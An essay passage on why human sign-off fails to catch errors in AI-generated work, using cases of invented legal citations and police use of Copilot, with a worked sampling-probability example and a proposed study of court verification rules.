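Deloitte's staff reviewed the AI's output, a senior police officer approved the report, and lawyers took professional responsibility for the documents they gave the courts. These sign-offs made it easier to decide whom to hold responsible afterwards, but they did not stop the errors.

A reviewer can do some honest checking and still miss an error. Suppose a report cites 100 sources and three of them do not exist. If the reviewer opens ten at random, the chance of picking at least one of the three is:

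1 − (90 × 89 × 88)/(100 × 99 × 98) = 27%

Opening 50 sources raises the chance to 88%. Finding one invented book should prompt the reviewer to check the rest, but someone who opens ten genuine sources may sign with more confidence than before. Looking up whether a source exists takes a minute or two, so an organisation can check every one. Reading each source to see whether it supports the text takes far longer, so a reviewer may reasonably do that only for the most important claims.

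Whether people check AI output depends partly on how much effort it takes and what they expect to find. Requiring them to sign that they have checked changes neither unless someone might verify that they did. An organisation can make this easier to verify by asking for evidence of the review, such as a copy of each source with the relevant passage marked. With that requirement, the solicitor in Al-Haroun's case would have had to find copies of 18 rulings that did not exist.

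Written reasons are weaker evidence, because an AI can supply those too. If the allegations against the Derbyshire detective are true, the case files contain justifications that came from Copilot but look like an officer's own judgement. A supervisor could not tell from them whether the officer had weighed the risks, and would learn more by asking the officer to explain the decision in person.

The chief constable's evidence to MPs shows another limit of sign-off by senior people. He was accountable for the force and answered MPs twice, but he relied on what his staff told him, and they had not told him about Copilot. Senior approval is a useful check only if the approver can trace a claim to its source or asks someone independent to do so. Nobody at the top of a large organisation can do this for every document, so they need to choose which claims to trace. The claims behind this recommendation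 were an obvious choice because it was unusual and had national consequences.

Courts are well placed to test whether a formal duty to verify makes a difference. When a court adopts such a rule, researchers could check every citation, challenged or not, in random samples of filings from before and after the change, and do the same for similar courts without the rule. If the share of filings with invented cases fell further where the rule applied, that would be good evidence that lawyers were checking more. If it fell equally everywhere, better AI or greater publicity would be a more likely explanation than the rule.
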